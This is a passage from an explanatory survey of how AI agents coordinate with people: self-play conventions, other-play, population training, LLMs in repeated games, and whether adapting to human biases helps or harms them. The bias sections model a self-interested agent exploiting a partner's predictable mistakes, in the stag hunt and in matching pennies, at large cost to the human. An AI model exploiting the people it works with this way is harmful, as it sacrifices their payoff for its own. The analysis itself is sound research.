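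Developers often train agents through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself and adjusts its policy to score higher. If the robot keeps right with probability *p*, and so does its copy, the expected payoff is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The score is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and rises in both directions. A robot that starts at 0.51 will therefore drift toward always keeping right, and one that starts at 0.49 toward always keeping left. Both end up with a perfect score of 1.

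If a developer trains two robots separately, they are as likely to learn different sides as the same one, so their expected payoff when they meet is 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a similar example of robots that learn to swerve left or right and crash half the time when they meet robots from another training run. With people, the payoff also depends on the conventions they already have. If 90% of people keep right, a robot that learned to keep right gets 0.9 with them on average, and one that learned to keep left gets 0.1. Both robots score 1 in self-play, so the developer can't tell from that score how well either will do with people.

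Self-play is much safer in two-player opposed games such as chess, where it matters little which equilibrium each player has learned.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that cooperation can fail badly in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. One type of self-play agent averaged 24.0 out of 25 with its training partner and 2.5 with agents from other training runs. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

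Separately trained agents do not always develop such private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated driving agents from separate training runs did about as well with each other as with partners from their own run. Coordinating with unfamiliar partners may be easier on roads than in Hanabi, because lanes guide every agent toward the same solution.

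### Learning from recorded people

The most direct remedy is to record how people play, train a model to imitate them, and train the agent to best-respond to that model. In the corridor, this would produce a robot that keeps right. Designers can also replace the recordings with simulated humans that have particular biases. Both methods assume that the next person will behave like the model and will keep doing so whatever the agent does.

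*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a model predicts people's behavior. In the experiment, 190 online workers moved toward assigned goals on a grid they shared with an AI agent. A model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted only 45% of their moves. A model trained on recorded moves predicted 79% of moves by people who were not in its training data, and 73% in a later experiment where participants chose their own goals. Training it required more than 100,000 recorded decisions for one simple task.

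### Training with many different partners

A designer without human data can generate a variety of artificial partners. In fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, the designer trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at several stages of training. A final agent then learns a best response to the whole collection. The designer assumes that a real person will resemble some member of that collection.

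Training with varied partners also helps only if the agent can find out which kind of partner it has. A corridor robot that must choose a side before seeing the person move gains nothing from training with partners who keep left half of the time, since its expected payoff is 0.5 on either side. Agents can observe plenty in Hanabi, but Hu and colleagues report that training a population of agents didn't help strangers coordinate there either.

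*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more specific weakness, in which an agent scores well on average across a population but cannot work with some of its members. The example uses a research version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food. An agent trained by fictitious co-play settled on making onion soup. It scored well with players who did the same but disrupted the plans of a player who wanted to make tomato soup.

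Suppose nine of ten training partners make onion soup and one makes tomato soup. An agent that always makes onion soup succeeds with 90% of them. An agent that first watches its partner loses some time and succeeds in 80% of games with either kind of partner. If training rewards the average success rate across the ten partners, the agent learns to always make onion soup. If training gives half of the weight to the tomato cook, always making onion soup scores 50%, and watching first is better.

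Li and colleagues' framework, Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), shifts the weights in this way. It adds one strategy at a time to a growing population, and trains each new strategy *s* to maximize

E<sub>*p*∼φ</sub>[*w*(*s*, *p*)] + α*w*(*s*, *s*),

where *w* is the payoff of a pair of strategies, and φ selects partners that coordinate badly with others more often. The second term rewards the strategy for working well with copies of itself, and α sets how much that counts. One version calculates φ with the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member contributes.

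To check for progress, COLE finds the partner with which each strategy in the population scores highest. If the newest strategy is the best partner for two of the three others, its "preference centrality" is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A value of 0 means it is the best partner for all of them. Li and colleagues applied this measure to an earlier population method and found that average rewards kept rising during training while many strategies still scored higher with older partners than with new ones.

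COLE provably converges, at least locally, to a strategy with a centrality of 0 if each training step works well enough. This guarantee applies to the artificial population, not to people. In a trial with 130 participants, people rated the COLE agent above the alternatives on several measures, but the reported gains in score came from games with unfamiliar AI agents and with a model that imitates people. The trial is therefore better evidence that people liked the agent than that they achieved more with it.

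### Ignoring arbitrary labels

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses neither human data nor a population. It rules out strategies that work only if both partners attach the same meaning to interchangeable labels, such as the colors in Hanabi. During training, the method randomly relabels the game for each player, so a code such as "the fifth color means discard" stops working. Formally, the agent's policy maximizes

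E<sub>φ</sub>[*J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>))],

where *J* is the shared payoff, π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the two players' policies, and φ is now a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because an agent paired with a copy of itself then gets a perfect score. But strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. Other-play picks the tenth lever, since it is the only one a stranger could identify without labels.

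In Hanabi, other-play raised the self-play agent's average score with unfamiliar agents from 2.5 to 15.3. It raised the score from 17.7 to 22.1 for a version of the agent that also learned to predict which cards were playable. Scores with the agents' own training partners barely changed.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. In comparisons of games with the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15, tied in two and did worse in three.

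This is good evidence that other-play helped people coordinate, though from a small sample. It also shows the limits of testing agents only on each other. The self-play agent had averaged 21.0 with agents that differed only in their random starting point, but did poorly with people. Some of the remaining gap between people and AI partners probably reflects skill, since the participants were still learning the game.

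Other-play assumes that the designer knows which labels are interchangeable. It also assumes a particular kind of partner. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the goal of this research as coordinating with other rational partners who make the same minimal assumptions and have no data about each other's behavior. Ordinary people don't fit this description because they bring conventions with them. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents that avoid specialized conventions fail with partners who use them.

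The corridor shows why. Left and right are interchangeable in the payoffs, so other-play swaps the partner's sides half of the time. The robot's expected payoff is then

½[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] + ½[2*p*(1 − *p*)] = ½,

whatever *p* is. The method gives the robot no reason to keep right, even though that would earn 0.9 with real people. Other-play can also leave several equally good policies that don't work with each other. *A New Formalism* proposes a shared rule for breaking such ties, but a person would not know the rule.

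### Partners who adapt too

These methods can all produce an agent that watches its partner and follows. This works if the partner has a fixed plan, but two players who both wait to follow can get stuck. A designer might try to avoid this by letting two adaptive agents learn together, but they may again develop conventions that only they understand.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in stages instead. The game is a version of Overcooked with three recipes, in which both cooks must supply an ingredient for the same dish. "Level-1" agents first learn to adapt to fixed, hand-designed policies. A "level-2" agent then learns to work with the level-1 agents, which are now frozen. Its partners still adapt during a game, but they can't develop a private code with it because their training has ended.

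The level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent learned to commit before its partner, which it did in 79.6% of episodes, and when it went first, the partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time. In effect, it became a Stackelberg leader and selected the equilibrium by making its choice visible early. This is harmless when all recipes are worth the same, but in the preferred-option game, an agent that moves first could impose its preferred option.

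Agents that learned together succeeded every time with their own training partners and 18.75% of the time with partners from other runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned the same recipe, which suggests that their codes covered more than the choice of dish. After nested training, the level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of episodes with adaptive partners it had not met, compared with 63% for the same type of agent trained only with fixed partners. Nested training also improved five other types of agent.

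When partners could make only some of the recipes, the level-2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to see how its partner reacted. If the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent switched to a different recipe 61% of the time. The team succeeded after only 21% of these switches, but never succeeded without one.

Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training doesn't create private codes if the hand-designed policies contain none, the training partners stay frozen, and each new agent learns to coordinate perfectly with all of those partners. The result is weaker than it sounds because they define a private code as one that is incompatible with every other solution, so an agent that coordinates perfectly with partners who don't use the code can't depend on it. The hard part is achieving perfect coordination, which the agents in the experiment didn't do.

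The theorem does not cover people, but the researchers ran a study with 25 participants. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and in 52.0% with PACE, an adaptive agent that had trained only with fixed partners. Delivery rates also rose over successive episodes with the level-2 agent but not with PACE. In simulations, nested training raised PACE's success rate from 56% to 83%, so the training method probably explains the difference better than the level-2 agent's design does.

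This is more encouraging than Seow and colleagues' rescue experiment, where reasoning one step further than the human brought no advantage with real people. One likely reason is that participants couldn't see the agent's choices, and so couldn't follow its lead.

### What the person thinks the agent is doing

If people adapt to what they see, the outcome depends on how they interpret the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues give the example of a person and an AI agent who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The person is closer to the hydrant. An agent that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make a long trip for the extinguisher. If the person is watching, the agent can start toward the hydrant, and the person will understand that they should fetch the extinguisher.

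In their model, the person updates their belief about the agent's goal *g* after each move:

*B*(*g*) ∝ λ(*g*) Π<sub>*t*</sub> π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *g*).

Here λ(*g*) is the person's initial belief that the agent has goal *g*, and π is how likely the person thinks move *a*<sub>*t*</sub> would be in situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub> if the agent had that goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, and the person thinks a step left is 70% likely under the first goal and 30% likely under the second. One step left raises the belief in the first goal from 50% to 70%, and a second step left raises it to 84%. Yu and colleagues take π from the recorded human moves because they assume that people expect the agent to move like a typical person, detours included.

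In an experiment, 300 people watched short recordings of agents' moves and guessed which of two goals each agent was heading for. They were right only about 55% to 60% of the time when the agents had not been trained to make their goals obvious. Accuracy was higher for agents that had this training, and highest when the training used the model based on real human moves.

In the main experiment, a human and an agent played a coordination game on a grid. Each could reach a star or a triangle, and they scored only if they reached the same shape without colliding. The researchers divided 400 people among five agents. The agent that took human beliefs into account did significantly better than all the others, and the self-play agent significantly worse. The agent trained on human data and the one trained by fictitious co-play did not differ significantly, so training on human data offered no clear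 advantage over training with varied artificial partners in this task.

The result mainly concerns equilibrium selection, because the human and the agent can easily reach a shape but have difficulty agreeing on which one. However, planning around a person's beliefs can backfire when that person isn't watching the agent. With simulated humans who tried to infer its goal, the belief-aware agent scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the agent trained on human data. With simulated humans who ignored it, the belief-aware agent scored 0.58 and the other 0.63. Pragmatic robots have the same problem when the human isn't teaching. The real participants seem to have watched the agent closely enough for belief-aware planning to help.

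### How language models coordinate

Developers do not usually train language models for a particular coordination game, but the models learn from text that describes many human conventions. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps by having five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The models were GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The journal received the paper in December 2023, so the models it tested are now several generations old.

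The table shows each model's points as a share of what it would have received if both players had always acted in its interest.

| Type of game | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win (one outcome is best for both) | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma family | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Unfair (outcomes favor one player) | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
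| Cyclic (preferences rotate) | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Biased (includes the preferred-option game) | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| Second-best (neither gets its ideal outcome) | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.692 | 0.763 |

Players can coordinate and still get low scores in the lower rows. In Akata and colleagues' version of the preferred-option game, a player gets 10 points when both choose its favorite option and 7 when both choose the other player's favorite. Two players who take turns perfectly would average 8.5 points, for a score of only 0.85.

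In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. This earned it more points because the partner kept cooperating. GPT-4 was just as rigid in the preferred-option game, but there it lost points. People often take turns in this game, so one test paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favorite every time and so matched the program in half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, that is worth 50 points, while alternating would have earned 85.

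GPT-4 had this problem even though, when asked, it correctly predicted the program's next move from the fifth round on, or from the third if it was only observing the game. When the researchers had it predict the program's move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 began to alternate from the fifth round and matched the program in about 80% of rounds.

This test measures skill more than equilibrium selection. The program alternates regardless of what GPT-4 does, so GPT-4 has only one best response. Against a partner who can yield, a player who always chooses their own favorite option might succeed, as the simulated "aware human" did in Waldner and colleagues' study.

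Akata and colleagues therefore also had 195 people play GPT-4, some with the prediction step and some without. In the preferred-option game, people matched more often and scored significantly higher when GPT-4 predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not change significantly. Participants were also more likely to think the version with the prediction step was human.

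*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such comparisons, lists the preferred-option game as a case where language models do worse than people. The experiment shows that one prompt improved coordination between people and GPT-4, but it doesn't establish that models do worse than people, because no participant played with another person.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a general overview from October 2026, still relies on these results for coordination games, although newer models may behave differently. Affonso's tournament used the same payoffs with 2026 models but had no human players. It also included a version that swapped which option favored which player, to check whether the models simply favored one label.

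Some studies of selection ask players to give the same answer as a partner when every matching answer pays the same. Someone told to name the same city as a stranger will look for one that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more than 20 models questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered under instructions to pick freely, to guess another person's answer, or to coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) adds an instruction to give a different answer from the partner's.

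The comparison between instructions is important for AI agents because two copies of one model may name the same city just because they share their training, whether or not they are trying to match. That agreement would not help a person who has a different city in mind.

### When people know that others may use AI

AI can also affect which equilibrium people reach when no AI agent is playing. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) studied this in a weakest-link game in April 2026. Each member of a four-person group divided 20 hours between a private project and a shared one. An hour on the private project paid 1 coin. The shared project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributed least.

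Any level of effort is an equilibrium if all four members choose it. If everyone puts in 20 hours, each gets 32 coins, and if everyone puts in none, each gets 20. But someone who puts in 20 hours while another member puts in none gets nothing. Full effort is payoff-dominant and zero effort is risk-dominant. If people consider only these two choices, full effort is worthwhile only when there is at least a 62.5% chance that the other three all choose it too. If they decide independently, each must be more than 85% likely to choose full effort. A small doubt about each person can therefore be enough to justify putting in no hours.

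The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half of them knew that nobody else in their group could use it either, while the other half knew that some members might. The first half put in an average of 12.62 hours and the second 10.4, a drop of 18%. Atella-Suri and Kube report the difference as 21%, calculated relative to the lower figure. They had predicted that the second half would put in more hours, because they expected people to think that AI advice would help others see the benefits of full effort.

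This looks like a change in equilibrium selection rather than skill. Nearly equal shares of both groups (85% and 86%) raised their own effort when the others' minimum effort rose. But the effort they expected from others fell from 11.38 hours to 9.41. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

The explanation remains uncertain. Atella-Suri and Kube measured beliefs after participants had chosen, so they may have reported lower expectations partly to justify their low effort. The second group also knew that the rules might favor others, and people might have reacted the same way to any unequal advantage. Each person played the game only once, after a public goods game in which possible AI use also reduced contributions.

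People had good reason to be unsure what AI would advise, because two models gave different advice when each was given the game 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero hours 81 times and the full 20 hours 11 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended 20 hours 95 times. If all three partners followed Gemini's advice, the chance that they would all make full effort would be about 86%, well above the 62.5% threshold. If one of them used ChatGPT instead, that chance would fall to about 10%. Advice from a single known source could act like the shared signal in a correlated equilibrium, but advice from unknown sources adds to the uncertainty.

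Other studies suggest that the effect depends on what people know. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a 2025 experiment by Dvorak and colleagues that found less coordination when an AI system took over a partner's decisions, but only if people knew this for certain. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation in mixed groups was influenced by members' behavior but not by the AI label. The label may matter most in a single encounter, before people have seen how their partner behaves.

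### Faster and more skilled partners

A more skilled agent can be a worse teammate. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) had teams play a Nintendo Switch game and replaced one human player with an automated one. Team performance fell, even though the automated player was better at the game than people were.

Some coordination problems require players to hold back. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), each member of a group chooses a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Suppose four players each choose 10 and the target is 44. If they learn that their total is 4 too low and each adds 4, the new total is 56. The language models were more volatile in their choices than people and more inclined to act. Success is mostly a matter of skill, since many combinations work equally well and the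 group only has to stop adjusting once it finds one.

Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, isolated the effect of speed by pairing people with a self-play agent in Overcooked. In one study, 91 people worked with the agent at its native speed of one action per frame. In another, 85 people worked with the same policy slowed to the pace of human players. They divided each human–AI team's score by the score of all-human or all-AI teams, whichever was higher. The ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed.

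Much of this increase may come from a lower benchmark. Two agents at full speed far outperformed human teams, but slowing them down removed that advantage, so the ratio would have risen even if the human–AI teams had delivered no more soup. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge that the slower pace did not improve overall team performance. The human–AI teams still did worse than both all-human and all-AI teams.

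The partners did divide the work differently. With the fast agent, people did more than their share of every task. The slower agent concentrated on putting onions in the pot, and people did more of the plating and delivery. Both agents used the same policy, so they can't have learned different conventions in training. The agent's timing apparently affected which division of labor the pair could reach during play, so even a difference in skill can influence equilibrium selection.

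In the cursor experiments, by contrast, a fast machine made people better off. That machine copied the person's position, so moving fast gave people quick feedback on their own choices. In Overcooked, a cook that follows its own plan probably gives people less time to respond when it moves faster. The Overcooked agent had also trained only with partners that acted at its own speed, so any human partner was unfamiliar. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents at many speeds, much as other researchers train them with many partners.

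## Does adapting to a human's fixed bias help or harm them?

Some of the training methods in the last section fit an AI agent to a model of how people play, including their mistakes. If the fit is good, the agent can predict the kinds of mistakes a person tends to make. A helpful agent could use these predictions to compensate for the mistakes, and a self-interested one could use them to win. The effects are easiest to work out when the bias is fixed, meaning the person keeps making the same kind of mistake whatever the agent does.

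### When best-responding cannot hurt

Suppose a person and an AI agent write a grant application together. They plan for the agent to write a long draft while the person checks the figures. The long draft is worth 10 to the person if they check the figures and 0 if they don't. The person forgets to check 40% of the time, so the plan is worth 6 on average. The agent could instead write a shorter draft and check the figures itself, which is worth 7 whatever the person does. An agent that knows this and wants the best result for the person will write the shorter draft.

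The general argument is just as short. Let *h* be the human's fixed strategy, and let *a*<sub>0</sub> be what the agent would do if it ignored the bias. The agent instead chooses

*a*\* = arg max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *a*).

By definition, *u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *a*\*) is at least as high as *u*<sub>H</sub>(*h*, *a*) for every *a*, including *a*<sub>0</sub>. Best-responding to the bias therefore cannot lower the human's expected payoff. This result requires that the agent maximizes the human's true payoff and knows the human's strategy, and that the strategy does not change.

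The result compares an agent that adapts with one that doesn't, not a biased human with an unbiased one. A person who always checked the figures would get 10. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) states the same limit: an agent that shares its partner's payoff can do no better with an error-prone partner than the best pair of strategies would do.

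The guarantee also holds only on average. In the 60% of cases where the person would have remembered, they get 3 fewer points with the shorter draft.

Knowing the true payoff may be the hardest condition to meet. An agent that treats a loss-averse person's caution as an error can make them worse off by their own standards, even if it predicts their behavior perfectly.

The argument extends to people whose choices depend on what the agent commits to, as long as the agent knows how they depend on it. But the best commitment may then include an action that is worse for the person in the situation where the agent takes it. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove this with a small example, and the following numbers were chosen to fit it. A person chooses between a prize worth 3 and a side room, where the agent can hand over either a prize worth 1 or nothing. The person follows the logit formula with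 β = 1. If the agent commits to handing over the smaller prize, the person goes to the side room 12% of the time and gets 2.76 on average. If the agent commits to handing over nothing, the person goes there only 5% of the time and gets 2.86 on average.

The agent therefore helps the person most by making the consequences of the mistake worse. Once the person is in the side room, though, giving them the prize is clearly better for them. No policy is best both before and after the mistake, and an agent raises the person's average payoff by keeping its commitment to withhold the prize even after the mistake.

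### When the agent has its own payoff

In the stag hunt from the first section, two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose the human hunts stag 70% of the time, even though the agent always hunts stag. The human then averages 3.7, which is 0.3 less than they would get by always hunting stag.

A self-interested agent gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches to hare and gains 0.2. The human now gets 3 when hunting hare and nothing when hunting stag, for an average of 0.9. The switch lowers the human's average payoff by 2.8, more than nine times what they were losing through their own errors.

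If the human hunts stag with probability *p*, the agent gains 3 − 4*p* by switching and the human loses 4*p*.

| Human hunts stag | Agent's gain from switching to hare | Human's loss | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.04 | 2.96 | −2.92 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 2.80 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 37.5% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.80 | 1.20 | +0.60 |

Switching harms the human most when the agent gains least from it. If the human hunts stag 74% of the time, the agent gains 0.04 points by switching and the human loses almost 3. An agent that maximized the sum of the two payoffs would switch only if the human hunted stag less than 37.5% of the time, and one that maximized only the human's payoff would never switch.

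Even a small weight on the human's payoff can prevent this. If the agent counts each point of the human's payoff as *w* points of its own, it switches only when 3 − 4*p* is greater than 4*pw*. At *p* = 0.7, a weight of just over 7% is enough to keep it hunting stag. The necessary weight rises as *p* falls, reaching 50% when the human hunts stag half the time.

These calculations assume that a self-interested agent finds its best response, which language models often don't do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group has to raise enough money to avoid a probable loss. The other five players in each game followed fixed scripts. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games. In 500 of the 1,000 games, the best response was to pay nothing, but the models always paid something.

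Four of the models did react to their partners, whose type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what the models paid. The level of risk, including how its effect differed between types of partner, accounted for at most 5%, compared with 50% for a player that always best-responds. A model that responds so little to risk might not exploit a human's bias as thoroughly as the table implies. But this protects the human only weakly, since it depends on the agent playing badly, and a model that misjudges its own interests may also misjudge the human's.

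### When a bias works as a commitment

A human can also gain when a self-interested agent adapts to their bias. In the preferred-option game, where the human would rather match on A and the agent on B, suppose the human always plays A out of stubbornness or habit, even when they have good reason to expect the agent to play B. An agent that learns this will play A too, as the learners did with Waldner and colleagues' simulated "aware human". The human then gets 2, three times their expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

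The human's stubbornness benefits them only because the agent adapts to it. Against an agent that always plays B, it is still a mistake, since the human gets 0 when they could have had 1.

Economists trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 about the value of being committed to a decision rule. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show how general it is. They consider players who maximize a distorted version of their payoffs because of overconfidence, altruism, spite or another disposition. The direct effect of the distortion is that a player no longer chooses the best action for their real payoff, but there is also an indirect effect because other players respond to the changed behavior.

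A small distortion directly lowers the player's payoff only slightly, because the payoff curve is almost flat near the best action, but its indirect effect need not be negligible. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion leaves the player better off than none.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), by the same economists, works through the case of optimism. To apply it here, suppose that a human and an AI agent each choose how much effort to put into a project, and that each player's effort makes the other's more productive. A player's payoff is

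(10 + 0.8 × the other's effort − own effort) × own effort.

The agent knows that the first number is 10, but the human may believe it is higher or lower. Each player best-responds given their beliefs. The table shows the actual payoffs once their efforts settle.

| What the human believes the 10 to be | Human's real payoff | Agent's real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (pessimist) | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 10 (realist) | 69.4 | 69.4 |
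| 13 (moderate optimist) | 72.0 | 81.9 |
| 20 (extreme optimist) | 61.2 | 114.8 |

The moderate optimist works too hard, but the agent works harder in response, and its extra help outweighs the wasted effort. If the human overestimates the 10 by *t*, their payoff changes by about 1.59*t* − 0.24*t*², so optimism raises the payoff only when the overestimate is below about 6.6. Any pessimism lowers it.

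In this project, moderate optimism helps both players. Changing the +0.8 to −0.8 turns the project into a contest, where each player's effort reduces the other's return. A human who believes the 10 is 11.4 then gains a little, from 12.8 to 13.2, because the agent puts in less effort. The agent's payoff falls from 12.8 to 10.5.

The theorem shows that some degree of a distortion benefits the player who has it, which could mean a little spite in a game where a little altruism would hurt. It doesn't show that people's actual biases have the right direction or size to help them. The main result also assumes that players can choose from a continuous range of actions and observe each other's preferences, although Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which a bias survives when observation is imperfect. In the stag hunt, which has only two actions, a slight tendency toward hare gains the human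 nothing from an agent that keeps hunting stag, and a larger one makes the agent stop hunting stag.

Commitment also has no value if the players share a payoff and would coordinate well anyway, since the human can't do better than the best joint outcome. If they might otherwise fail to coordinate, commitment could help them settle on one of several equally good equilibria. For example, if one person always keeps right in a corridor, the other can avoid a collision by doing the same.

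### When the agent wins by prediction

In matching pennies, suppose the agent wins a point from the human if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A human who plays heads 60% of the time loses nothing on average against an agent that plays heads and tails equally often, because each player wins half the rounds. But an agent that notices the bias will always play heads. It wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, so the human loses an average of 0.2 points per round.

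The human's bias doesn't lower their payoff until the agent adapts to it. An agent trying to help the human win could use the same information to play tails every time, and the human would then gain 0.2. The agent's knowledge of the bias therefore doesn't in itself help or harm the human.

*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) shows that an exploiter needs little information. It studies repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, both players have the same options, and every action beats at least one action and loses to at least one other. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. The biased player knows the rules. The exploiter sees what the biased player chose in each round, but doesn't know which actions beat which and never finds out who won.

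An earlier algorithm guarantees an exploiter in this position about as many wins as losses against any opponent. Blum and Dutz show that an exploiter who knows the type of bias can win nearly every round. Their simplest biased player always plays whatever would have beaten the exploiter's last action. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter plays rock, paper and scissors once each, and the biased player responds with paper, scissors and rock. From these responses, the exploiter learns which action beats which and can predict the biased player's next move. If the exploiter last played rock, the biased player will play paper next, so the exploiter plays scissors. In a game with *n* actions, the exploiter wins every round after the first *n* + 1.

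Another biased player commits the gambler's fallacy. They assume that the exploiter's least-used action is "overdue" and play whatever beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter learns what it needs in the early rounds and then stops playing scissors. The biased player keeps playing rock because they expect scissors, and the exploiter wins every time with paper. With *n* actions, the winning streak begins no later than round 3*n*, which is round nine in this game.

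Blum and Dutz also show how to beat players who stay with a winning action and switch after a loss. They cite an experiment in which people playing rock-paper-scissors followed roughly this pattern, but the theorems require a biased player who follows a rule exactly. Against the noisy human in matching pennies, the best possible exploiter still loses 40% of rounds. A player with a consistent bias can therefore lose heavily to an opponent who knows almost nothing, but the results don't establish how much real people would lose.

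An agent that always plays heads is also predictable itself, and a human who noticed could win every round by playing tails.

### When the agent misjudges the human

An agent usually has to estimate a person's strategy from their past behavior, and a small error can hurt the person much more than the agent. Suppose the human in the stag hunt hunts stag 80% of the time, but a self-interested agent estimates 70%. The agent switches to hare and gets 3, when staying with stag would have earned it an average of 3.2. The human's average falls from 3.8 to 0.6.

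Such an error could easily happen by chance. If the agent estimates the rate from ten rounds, there is a 32% probability that the human hunted stag in seven or fewer of them, which puts the estimate below the 75% threshold. After 100 rounds, the probability that the estimate falls below the threshold is still about 9%.

If this kind of error makes the agent's estimate of what each action will earn wrong by at most δ, the agent itself loses at most 2δ compared with choosing the best action. At worst, it overrates the action it chooses by δ and underrates the best one by δ. In the example, the agent thinks stag will earn 2.8 when it would really earn 3.2, so δ is 0.4 and the agent loses at most 0.8.

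That limit applies only to the payoff the agent is maximizing. The human loses four times as much as the limit allows, because the agent didn't consider their payoff when choosing. When the two share a payoff, the limit applies to both. If the person writing the grant application checks the figures 75% of the time but the agent estimates 60%, the agent writes the shorter draft and both get 7 instead of 7.5. Small errors about a person are therefore much less dangerous when the agent shares the person's goal.

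An agent can also predict a person's behavior perfectly and still choose badly if it is wrong about what the outcomes are worth. Blum and Dutz construct a six-action game in which the exploiter adopts a mistaken payoff table that fits everything it has seen and correctly predicts every move the biased player makes. The exploiter expects to win every round, but it ties one in three and loses the rest. Since it never sees the results, it has no reason to revise the table. An assistant that learns only from what users do, and not from how things turn out for them, could keep making a similar mistake.

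Pragmatic robots can also misjudge the human's strategy by mistaking someone who is simply doing a task for someone who is teaching. This error can do harm even when the human and the robot share the same payoff.

### Does modeling bias help in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated humans, whose biases the researchers chose. Kleine Büning and colleagues used two kinds of environment to test agents that allow for a partner's errors. In the first, the partner moved a cart around a grid to collect three rewards while the agent decided which doors to unlock. The second consisted of randomly generated problems with 200 states. The agents knew the rewards and kept two sets of estimates, one of what would really happen given the partner's errors and one of what the partner expected to happen.

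These agents did better than agents that played their part of the best joint plan. The advantage was largest when the partner made the most errors and almost disappeared when the partner was nearly optimal. We would expect this from the no-harm argument, but it was not guaranteed because the agents' planning methods were approximate.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) considers people who have poor memories but choose sensibly given what they remember. In its example, someone looking for a misplaced phone checks several unlikely places because they have forgotten where they last used it. The search looks irrational to an observer with a perfect memory.

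In the experiment, a simulated user starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two ends at the top is correct. The user has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the correct end. Arriving sooner earns a higher reward. At every step, each memory of the object is erased with probability θ.

Different values of θ produced recognizably different behavior:

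- With perfect memory, the user looked once and went straight to the right end.
- At θ = 0.4, the user looked at the object for longer, to store more memories of it. A single memory then has only a 22% chance of surviving three steps, but there is a 70% chance that at least one of five will survive.
- At θ = 0.7, the user often forgot on the way and went back to check.
- At θ = 1, the user didn't bother to look and guessed.

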